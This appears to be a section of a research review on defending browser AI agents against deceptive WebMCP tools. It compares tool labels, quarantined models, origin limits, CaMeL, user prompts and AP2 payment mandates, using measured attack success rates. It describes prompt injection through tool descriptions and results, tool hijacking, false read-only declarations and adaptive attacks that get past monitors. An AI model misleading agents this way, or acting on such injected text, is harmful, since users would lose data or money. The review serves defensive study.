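When a script registers a tool, the browser issues it a credential that other scripts cannot forge, and only a script with that credential can remove or replace the tool. Attacks that removed or overwrote a genuine tool succeeded in all 20 runs without the credential and in none with it. The credential protects whichever script registers a name first, so a hostile script can still take an unused name before the honest script does.

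The browser also gives each tool a colored label. Green tools have a valid credential and behave as declared, so the agent may use them directly. Yellow tools have a valid credential but declare that they change something, so they need a light check of their text. Red tools have no valid credential or have violated their declaration, and the system isolates or blocks them.

To inspect the text, the researchers use two copies of the same language model. One copy, the quarantined model, reads tool descriptions, input schemas and results but cannot call tools. The other can call tools but receives only text that has passed inspection. An injected instruction may still mislead the quarantined model but can't make it send data or place an order.

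Lee and colleagues compared four set-ups. An attack succeeded if the agent called the malicious tool and the attacker received the data:

| Defense | Attack in a description | Attack in a result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69 of 80 | 42 of 80 |
| Browser labels only | 71 of 80 | 38 of 80 |
| Text stripping | 25 of 80 | 2 of 80 |
| Quarantined model | 0 of 80 | 2 of 80 |

The labels failed to stop attacks through tool descriptions because the hostile script had a valid credential for its own tool. The script ran with the page's origin, like the site's own code, and the browser had no way to identify which scripts the site's owner trusted. A valid credential shows that the same script still controls the tool, but not that the script is trustworthy. The labels failed to stop attacks through tool results because the browser assigns a label at registration, before the tool has returned anything.

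The researchers suggest that the labels made description attacks slightly more effective by presenting malicious tools as trustworthy. This is possible, but the difference between 69 and 71 is far too small to show it. The drop from 42 to 38 is equally weak evidence that labels helped.

Text stripping removes the suspect text by rule without judging what it means. It worked well on results, since the software can replace a whole result with a placeholder. It worked less well on descriptions because the agent could still see each tool's name, and some names were enough to prompt a call. In a separate test of stripping, between 0 and 70 percent of attacks succeeded, depending on the name, while none succeeded against the quarantined model.

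The quarantined model's two failures in the main test also came from calls prompted by a tool's name. The tool that collected the data had a clean description and returned a harmless status message, so neither inspection had anything to flag. Lee and colleagues point out that their content check catches the text that persuades an agent to make a harmful call, but not the harmful call itself.

Injected text can also affect an agent after the tool that delivered it is gone. In another test, the agent moved to a different page of the same web application after reading a malicious result. Removing the old page's tools lowered attack success only from 80 to 70 percent, because the text was still in the agent's conversation. The complete system also stopped treating that text as trusted, and no attack succeeded.

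### Counting completed tasks

A defense could stop every attack by stopping the agent from doing anything, so Lee and colleagues also counted completed tasks. Under the description attack, agents finished 66 of 80 tasks with no defense and 56 of 80 with the quarantined model. On these two figures alone, the defense would appear to have reduced the number of completed tasks by ten.

The attack changed how many tasks the agents finished. In the shopping scenario, the malicious tool's name seems to have made agents go further through checkout, so they completed the task more often while also giving away data. In other tests, the attack distracted them and they completed fewer tasks. The completion rate under attack is therefore a poor measure of how well an agent normally works.

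Without any attack, agents finished 61 of 80 tasks, five more than the 56 finished with the quarantined model. The difference could easily be chance (p = 0.48), but with 80 runs on each side, the data are also compatible with a drop of as much as 20 percentage points. To find out how much the defense reduces task completion on honest sites, researchers would have to run it many more times with no attacker present and compare the results with undefended runs.

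### What 0 of 80 means

The quarantined model stopped all 80 description attacks, but its true failure rate need not be zero. Suppose each attack has the same probability *p* of succeeding, independently of the others. The probability of seeing no successes in 80 runs is then (1 − *p*)⁸⁰. To find the highest rate that remains reasonably compatible with the result, set this equal to 5 percent:

(1 − *p*)⁸⁰ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/80 = 3.75%.

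According to the rule of three, if no attack succeeds in *n* runs, the upper limit of the 95 percent confidence interval for the attack success rate is about 3/*n*. A defence that lets through 37 of every 1,000 attacks could therefore still have produced 0 successes in 80 runs. Lowering the limit to 0.1 percent would require about 3,000 runs without a success.

The success rate of the attacks in results is also uncertain. Two successes in 80 are compatible with a true rate from about 0.3 to 9 percent, so the table doesn't show that the quarantined model handles descriptions better than results.

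Even the 3.75 percent may be too optimistic, because the calculation treats the 80 runs as independent samples of the attacks an agent might meet. Lee and colleagues repeated each scenario 20 times, so the runs cover only a few situations. They also used fixed attacks. A simulated attacker who adapted to the defense got past the description checks in 15 of 16 cases.

Results on fixed attacks can mislead in this way for other agents too. The injections Chen and colleagues had collected succeeded on at most 4 percent of tasks when used unchanged. After software revised them for each agent, they succeeded on 31 percent of tasks with Claude Sonnet 5 and 95 percent with Kimi K2.

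### False descriptions that contain no instruction

The description of the dishonest cart tool could match an honest tool's word for word. A classifier that reads only the description would then have to flag both tools or neither. So would the quarantined model, however capable it is, because the tools differ in what the shop's server does.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) came close to testing this in *WAInjectBench*. (This is not the Liu who tested the 15 detectors.) They gave five detectors 248 pieces of text from an attack in which a website tries to get agents to enter personal details. Human annotators had found explicit instructions in 62 of them. Three detectors caught 92 to 100 percent of these, but none of the five caught any of the other 186, which had no explicit instructions. By the rule of three, a detector with that record probably catches fewer than 2 percent of such texts.

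One detector did catch 8 percent of the manipulated image captions, another group of texts without instructions. The detectors are older than those in the 2026 tests, and none of the texts were WebMCP descriptions. Newer detectors may do better with odd or manipulative text, but that may not help them catch an ordinary sentence about a cart total.

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) makes a similar point about filters that try to separate malicious text from normal text. It says that detecting a well-developed attack becomes as hard for a filter as "detecting a lie or misinformation", often without the necessary context. For the cart tool, that context would include the code on the shop's server.

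A critic has the same problem. When the shopper asks for her cart total, the agent plans to call a tool named for showing it, with no inputs, so the call matches the request. Keeping the critic from seeing the page protects it from injected text, but it still relies on a name that the page's author chose. It might well reject finalizeCart, which is honestly described but ambiguous, and approve a deceptively described tool with a clearer name.

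*Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) describes ProvenanceGuard, which blocks calls that it can't trace to the user's request. Its designers assume that tool developers label tools that change something, and the system uses those labels to filter calls before the main check. A tool with a false read-only label could therefore avoid the main check.

A critic is more useful when the inputs reveal the problem. In the dress search, it could object to sending the shopper's pregnancy status because people can usually find a dress without disclosing it. It would have more trouble with a delivery tool that asks for an address and then passes it to an advertiser, since delivery requires an address. Tool-Guard's check on inputs wouldn't help, because the address came from the shopper.

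Monitoring is the only part of WebMCP-Phalanx that checks what a tool does. While a tool runs, the browser watches for network requests and changes to the page, and compares them with the tool's declaration. If a tool declared read-only does something else, its label turns red, and the agent sees the new label in the tool's result. Until then, a false declaration helps the tool, because the labeling rules give a tool declared read-only a green label at the start, while a tool declared to change something gets a yellow label and an extra check.

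Lee and colleagues describe a tool that is described as read-only but makes a network request. An honest cart tool may also need to contact the shop's server to get the total. A strict rule would flag both tools, and a rule that allowed requests to the shop would pass both. Like ShieldNet, the monitor should do better against a third-party script that contacts an unrelated company, though it can attribute a page change to the wrong cause when several things happen at once.

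As with ShieldNet, even a correct alarm comes after the tool has acted. It can warn the shopper and stop the agent from calling the tool again, but it can't undo the first call.

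## Trials of defences that limit what a call can do

A developer can also assume that an agent will sometimes act on a false description, and limit the harm. The agent may still call the wrong tool, but it has little private data to pass on, or the tool can't charge the user's card without approval. Chrome for Developers recommends keeping the agent to sites that the task requires, giving a tool personal information only when the tool needs it, and asking the user before actions that change something.

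Ordinary software can enforce some of these limits as fixed rules, which apply no matter how persuasive the site's text is. But applying the rules requires correct facts, such as who registered a tool or what a purchase costs, and those facts may come from the deceptive site itself.

### Limits on which sites an agent may use

Browsers prevent one site from reading another's data, but an agent that works on both sites can carry data between them. Parker describes a design for Chrome, called Agent Origin Sets, that is meant to limit this. For each task, a gating function decides which origins are relevant and sorts them into those the agent may only read and those it may also act on. An agent buying ingredients for a recipe, for example, might have read-only access to the recipe site but be able to fill a cart on the grocer's site.

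The gating function doesn't receive untrusted web content, so text on a page can't get that page's origin added to the list. The model also never receives embedded frames whose origins aren't on the list. Another rule limits the web addresses the model writes to known, public ones, because an address can contain private data. Google first shipped a simpler version that tracks only the sites where the agent may act. Parker gives no success rates for either version.

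The shop with the dishonest cart tool would be on the list, since the shopper sent her agent there. The limit could still keep the agent from accessing her email while it shops, so a dishonest tool would have less to collect, but it wouldn't stop the tool from placing an order.

It would do little against a third-party script on the shop's page, because the script runs with the shop's origin. The list also restricts only the agent, so if the agent passes an address to the script's tool, the script can forward it to another company from inside the page, unless the site's own security rules block the request.

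WebMCP has its own origin rules. It is available only on pages whose origin stays the same throughout a tool's lifetime, and tool authors can choose which other sites may see their tools (Google, 2026). These rules protect a site's tools from other sites, but not from scripts that the site has loaded into its own page.

### Limits on what a tool receives

*WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* reports tests of two simple defenses. One ties a tool's name to the origin that registered it and rejects a later tool with the same name from a different origin. The other intercepts calls to third-party tools and restricts which input fields they can receive. The researchers tried each defense on the attacks it was meant for:

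| Attack | Defense | Success without it | Success with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace a genuine tool | Name tied to origin | 94% | 0% |
| Take a genuine tool's name first | Name tied to origin | 100% | 0% |
| Misleading description | Restricted inputs | 59% | 0% |
| Very long description | Restricted inputs | 36% | 0% |
| Misleading description plus an untrue readOnlyHint | Restricted inputs | 61% | 0% |

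In most attempts the agent still called the attacker's chosen tool, but no data reached the attacker. The researchers conclude that misleading an agent and obtaining its data are separate outcomes. Their earlier tests couldn't separate the two, because the malicious tool sent the data to the attacker as soon as the agent called it. Counting only calls would have made these defences look nearly useless. Agents completed about as many tasks with the defences as without them.

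If software withholds the sensitive fields from every third-party tool, those tools can't leak them, so these zeros mainly confirm that the rule worked as written. It is harder to establish whether the software can identify which tools are third-party.

The zero result for taking a name first is also puzzling, because a rule that rejects the second tool to use a name should protect an impostor that registers before the genuine tool. Perhaps the software already had a record of which origin the name belonged to, but the researchers don't explain this.

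Restricting inputs may keep a misled agent from losing data, but it wouldn't help with the deceptively described cart tool, which takes no inputs. The call itself places the order, so the shopper loses her money as soon as the agent makes it.

The restriction in the tests also applied only to third-party tools, so a dishonest site owner's own tools would have been exempt. Chrome's advice on personal information covers all tools, including the site owner's, but neither that advice nor a critic can keep an address from a delivery tool that needs it.

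### Scripts that share an origin

The June researchers enforced both rules in software between the agent and the page. They simulated the information about where each tool came from, which a browser would not have because it gives the shop's own code and an advertising company's script the same origin.

The same problem limited the browser labels that Lee and colleagues tested in August. The June results therefore show how well the limits could work if the browser knew who had written each tool.

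Lee and colleagues propose two additions to WebMCP, neither of which they tested. The browser would record which script registered each tool, because a hostile script can fake the information JavaScript provides about where code came from. The site would also declare which scripts it trusts to offer tools, much as it can already list permitted script sources.

Such a declaration would probably work best against a script that the owner loaded for some other purpose. The owner of a Shopify store would have to trust Shopify's script, so the list wouldn't help if someone tampered with that script. The list also wouldn't stop a dishonest owner, who would put her own code on it.

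### Separating the plan from the data

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, restricts an agent more thoroughly. It divides the work between two language models, so that the one that decides what to do never reads untrusted text. *CaMeLoT* (2026), a later extension, describes how it works:

1. A privileged model reads the user's request and writes a plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python.
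2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools.
3. A second model, which can't call tools, extracts information from untrusted text when the plan requires it.
4. The interpreter labels each value with where it came from and who may read it.
5. Before each call, a policy examines the tool, its inputs and their labels, and allows or denies the call.

Suppose a user asks her agent to email a shop's opening hours to a friend. Text hidden on the shop's page can't add a step to the plan, because the model that wrote the plan never sees the page. The text could still give the wrong hours. If it somehow supplied a different recipient, the label would show that the address came from the page, and the policy could deny the call.

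*Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (Louck, Dvir and Stulman, 2026) reports that CaMeL's separation lowers utility, roughly how well the agent does its tasks, by several points. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) objects that even restricted Python is hard to analyze before it runs, which weakens any guarantee about where information can go. CaMeLoT addresses this kind of problem with temporal logic, a formal way to state rules about the order of events, so that software can check a plan in advance. Parker names CaMeL as a partial inspiration for Chrome's User Alignment Critic.

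Michael and Roesner (2026) write in their survey of permission systems, *How Agents Ask for Permission*, that designs of this kind struggle to stay flexible while a task is running. This would be a particular problem with WebMCP. Google notes that an agent has to visit a site to learn whether it offers tools, so the privileged model can't have a list of a shop's tools when it first receives the request. It would need their names and descriptions before it could plan to use them, so text from the site would reach the model that CaMeL is meant to protect.

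Lee and colleagues argue that CaMeL assumes the system already knows which content to distrust, and that WebMCP provides no reliable way to know this. Labeling a false description as untrusted also wouldn't correct it. The privileged model would still plan to call the cart tool and report the total. The inputs would contain no private data, so the policy would allow the call unless it treated every tool from the shop as untrusted. CaMeL can limit where data goes, but it seems to depend on an honest definition to limit what a tool does. This follows from CaMeL's design, but nobody has tested it on a falsely described web tool.

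### How people answer an agent's prompts

An agent can also leave the decision to its user. Chrome's agent asks the user before it opens certain banking or medical sites and before it signs in with a saved password. The browser can recognize both situations without relying on how the site describes itself. Parker is more cautious about purchases and messages, writing that the agent "will try to pause" beforehand to get permission or let the user complete the step.

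Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested how well people make such decisions. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in the software industry, supervised a simulated agent through a day of email, travel and shopping. The agent proposed 18 actions. The day's tasks required 11 of them, and nobody had requested the other seven, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Each prompt described the action truthfully in plain language, including any amount or recipient.

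One group of 34 people had to approve or reject each action. They allowed 94 percent of the required actions and 40 percent of the unrequested ones. Nearly a third of the unrequested actions they approved were calls to the airport to confirm a flight, which many people would find harmless. Without those calls, the approval rate for unrequested actions falls to 32 percent. But 11 of the 34 approved the lounge pass, and 12 let the agent read private messages.

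Another group set rules in advance for spending, deleting, sending and reading private information. They could forbid these actions, but 114 of their 140 rules had the agent ask for permission instead. They then blocked only about 40 percent of the unrequested actions, compared with 60 percent in the group that decided on each action individually. Yan added some participants to the group with rules after random assignment had ended, so the comparison is weaker than in a fully randomized experiment.

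This study lasted about 11 minutes and put no real money at risk. People who use agents for work see far more prompts. Anthropic reports in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that users of its programming agent approve 97 percent of permission prompts. Most of the commands are probably safe, so the high approval rate doesn't necessarily mean users are careless.

The blog Hyrax reports a more revealing test by Anthropic, in which people stopped 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6 percent). The rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. An automatic classifier stopped 89 percent of the same commands. Anthropic used these results to explain why it had made automatic review the default, so it had an interest in the comparison. Still, the decline during a session fits what Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval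 fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

Yan's participants stopped a much larger share of unwanted actions than the people in Anthropic's test, perhaps partly because they saw plain descriptions of consequences instead of computer commands. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and found that approval prompts had contributed to 31 of them by showing a command but not what it would do to the user's files. In 80 reports, users had let the agent proceed without asking, some because they would otherwise have faced hundreds of prompts in a session. All the reports involved something going wrong, so they don't show how often approvals fail.

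In interviews and a survey, *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) found that how closely software practitioners watched an agent depended on the apparent risk, their trust in the agent, how much time they had and how tired they were. A busy person has little reason to look closely at a prompt for a tool described as only showing a cart total.

### Prompts that repeat the site's description

Clearer permission prompts help only if they are accurate. If the browser builds its prompt from the cart tool's false description, it asks the shopper whether her agent may view the cart total. She could read this carefully and reasonably approve. Her approval adds no protection, because she and the agent have relied on the same description.

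Yan's participants never faced this problem, since their descriptions were honest. Yan also built working software in which a language model sorts MCP tools into categories such as spending and deleting, so that a user's rules can apply to them. The model uses each tool's name, description and input schema. In tests on ordinary tools, the software failed to stop 14 percent of the tools that a user's rule should have blocked. Yan didn't test deliberately misleading metadata, but a rule against spending money would probably miss a cart tool described as read-only.

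Some permission systems rely on a tool's author even more directly. Michael and Roesner reviewed 21 proposed systems and found that six treat third-party tools as possible adversaries, while others explicitly trust the companies that provide them. AC4A, one of the trusting systems, uses enforcement functions supplied with the tools, so a dishonest shop would write both a tool's description and the function meant to restrict it.

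Lee and colleagues' design for WebMCP would prompt the user only about tools with a red label, and the deceptively described cart tool would start out with a green one. WebMCP's draft also lets a tool request the user's input while it runs, but a developer trying to hide a purchase wouldn't use this feature.

A browser could show a more honest prompt, such as "The shop describes this tool as showing a total. Nobody has verified this." But this warning would apply to nearly every tool on the web, so users would soon stop reading it. A useful prompt needs information from someone other than the site, or terms that the site can't later ignore.

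### Payments tied to exact terms

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google introduced in 2025, is designed to provide such terms. AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* assumes that "preventing prompt injection attacks is infeasible" and treats every agent as a potential attacker. The protocol therefore checks whether the user approved the purchase, rather than whether a site's text has misled the agent.

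AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* describes a purchase with the user present roughly as follows:

1. The merchant sends the agent a digitally signed checkout, which lists what it is selling and the price.
2. The agent passes the terms to a "trusted surface", a screen that must work without a language model.
3. The screen shows the user the terms. If she approves, it produces two signed authorizations, called mandates, one for the checkout and one for the payment.
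4. The company that holds her payment details verifies the payment mandate before it releases a credential for this purchase.
5. The merchant verifies the checkout mandate, and its payment processor verifies that the credential is for this checkout.

A hash, the same kind of fingerprint that Invariant Labs recommended for tool descriptions, ties these steps together. If *C* is the signed checkout and *H* is the hash function, both mandates have to contain the same value:

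hash in checkout mandate = hash in payment mandate = *H*(*C*).

If the shopper approves a kettle for $40 and someone later substitutes a checkout for $400, *H*(*C*) changes and the approval no longer matches. A dishonest merchant could skip its own check, but other companies verify the payment.

The payment system lets the shop collect only the price shown on the screen, so the shop can't use an approval for $40 to collect $400. A prompt about a tool sets no such limit, because it relies on a description that the shop doesn't have to honor. Even with the payment screen, the shop still writes the product's name and can still send a bad kettle.

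If AP2 were the shop's only way to collect money, the dishonest cart tool could create an order, but the shop couldn't collect payment for it because the shopper hadn't approved a checkout. In the original example, however, she has a card saved with the shop, and the shop could charge it outside AP2 without any of these checks.

When the user isn't present, she approves limits in advance, such as which merchants the agent may pay and how much it may spend. The agent can then approve any purchase within them. According to AP2's documentation, these limits bound the worst outcome even if the agent makes a poor choice. But they work only if someone sets them, and Louck and colleagues found that AP2's sample agent for purchases made in the user's absence sets limits on merchants and amounts, while the one for purchases made with the user present leaves them empty. That omission matters less if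 the user examines the final checkout, but then the protection again depends on her attention.

Louck and colleagues also tested purchases in which every signature was valid but the merchant had misled the agent. The merchant's product listing contained a false factual claim but no instructions to the agent. The agent recommended a more expensive product than the one that met the request in 73.3 percent of tests with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, 23.3 percent with an older version, and 1.2 percent with another company's model. The payment checks did not reject these purchases because the cart listed the expensive product at its correct price.

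This attack is closer to a false tool description than most attacks in earlier studies, because the text contains a lie but no command. Louck and colleagues' defence, A-VIP, compares the cart with the products and prices the merchant displayed. It blocked attacks that made the two differ, with no false alarms, but it couldn't block the false claim. To address such claims, A-VIP has the agent ask the user before choosing the more expensive of two matching products, unless the user has already set a budget.

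Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mandate*, reached a similar conclusion about AP2 as a whole. They found that valid signatures don't ensure that a purchase reflects what the user wanted if someone has manipulated the agent beforehand. They cataloged 48 threats, rated eight high-risk in at least one kind of deployment, and demonstrated all eight in a test system they built because no complete public deployment was available. The evidence on AP2 therefore comes from sample software and test systems, and none of it involves WebMCP tools.

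AP2 also covers only payments, so it wouldn't stop a tool from a third-party script from collecting a shopper's address, or a shop from adding her to a mailing list.

### Each defense against each deceiver

No trial tested any of these defences against a site owner who misdescribes a WebMCP tool, so every table entry about such an owner is an inference. The measurements for third-party scripts come from simulated conditions that current browsers don't provide.

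| Defense | Dishonest site owner | Third-party script on an honest site |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on which sites the agent may use | Inferred: keeps data from unrelated sites away from the shop, but doesn't stop a secret order | Inferred: gives the same protection for other sites' data, but can't separate the script from the shop |
| Tool names tied to an origin | Inferred: no help, since the owner's tools have the correct origin | Measured: replacement attacks fell from 94–100% to 0% with simulated origins. Inferred: no help when scripts share an origin |
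| Limits on a tool's inputs | Inferred: can withhold details the task doesn't need, but not an address needed for delivery | Measured: data leaks fell from 36–61% to 0% with simulated origins. Inferred: a limit on third-party tools fails if the browser can't identify them |
| CaMeL's separation of plan and data | Inferred: can limit data, but the plan still relies on the false description | Inferred: the same, and its labels may not distinguish the script from the shop |
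| Confirmation by the user | Inferred: little help if the prompt repeats the description. Measured only with honest prompts: people approved 40% of unrequested actions | Inferred: the same, and the user may trust the prompt more because she trusts the site |
| AP2 | Inferred: prevents an unapproved charge if the shop can't charge a saved card. Measured for product listings, not tools: a false claim changed the agent's choice in up to 73.3% of tests | Inferred: prevents an unapproved charge under the same condition, but doesn't protect other data |
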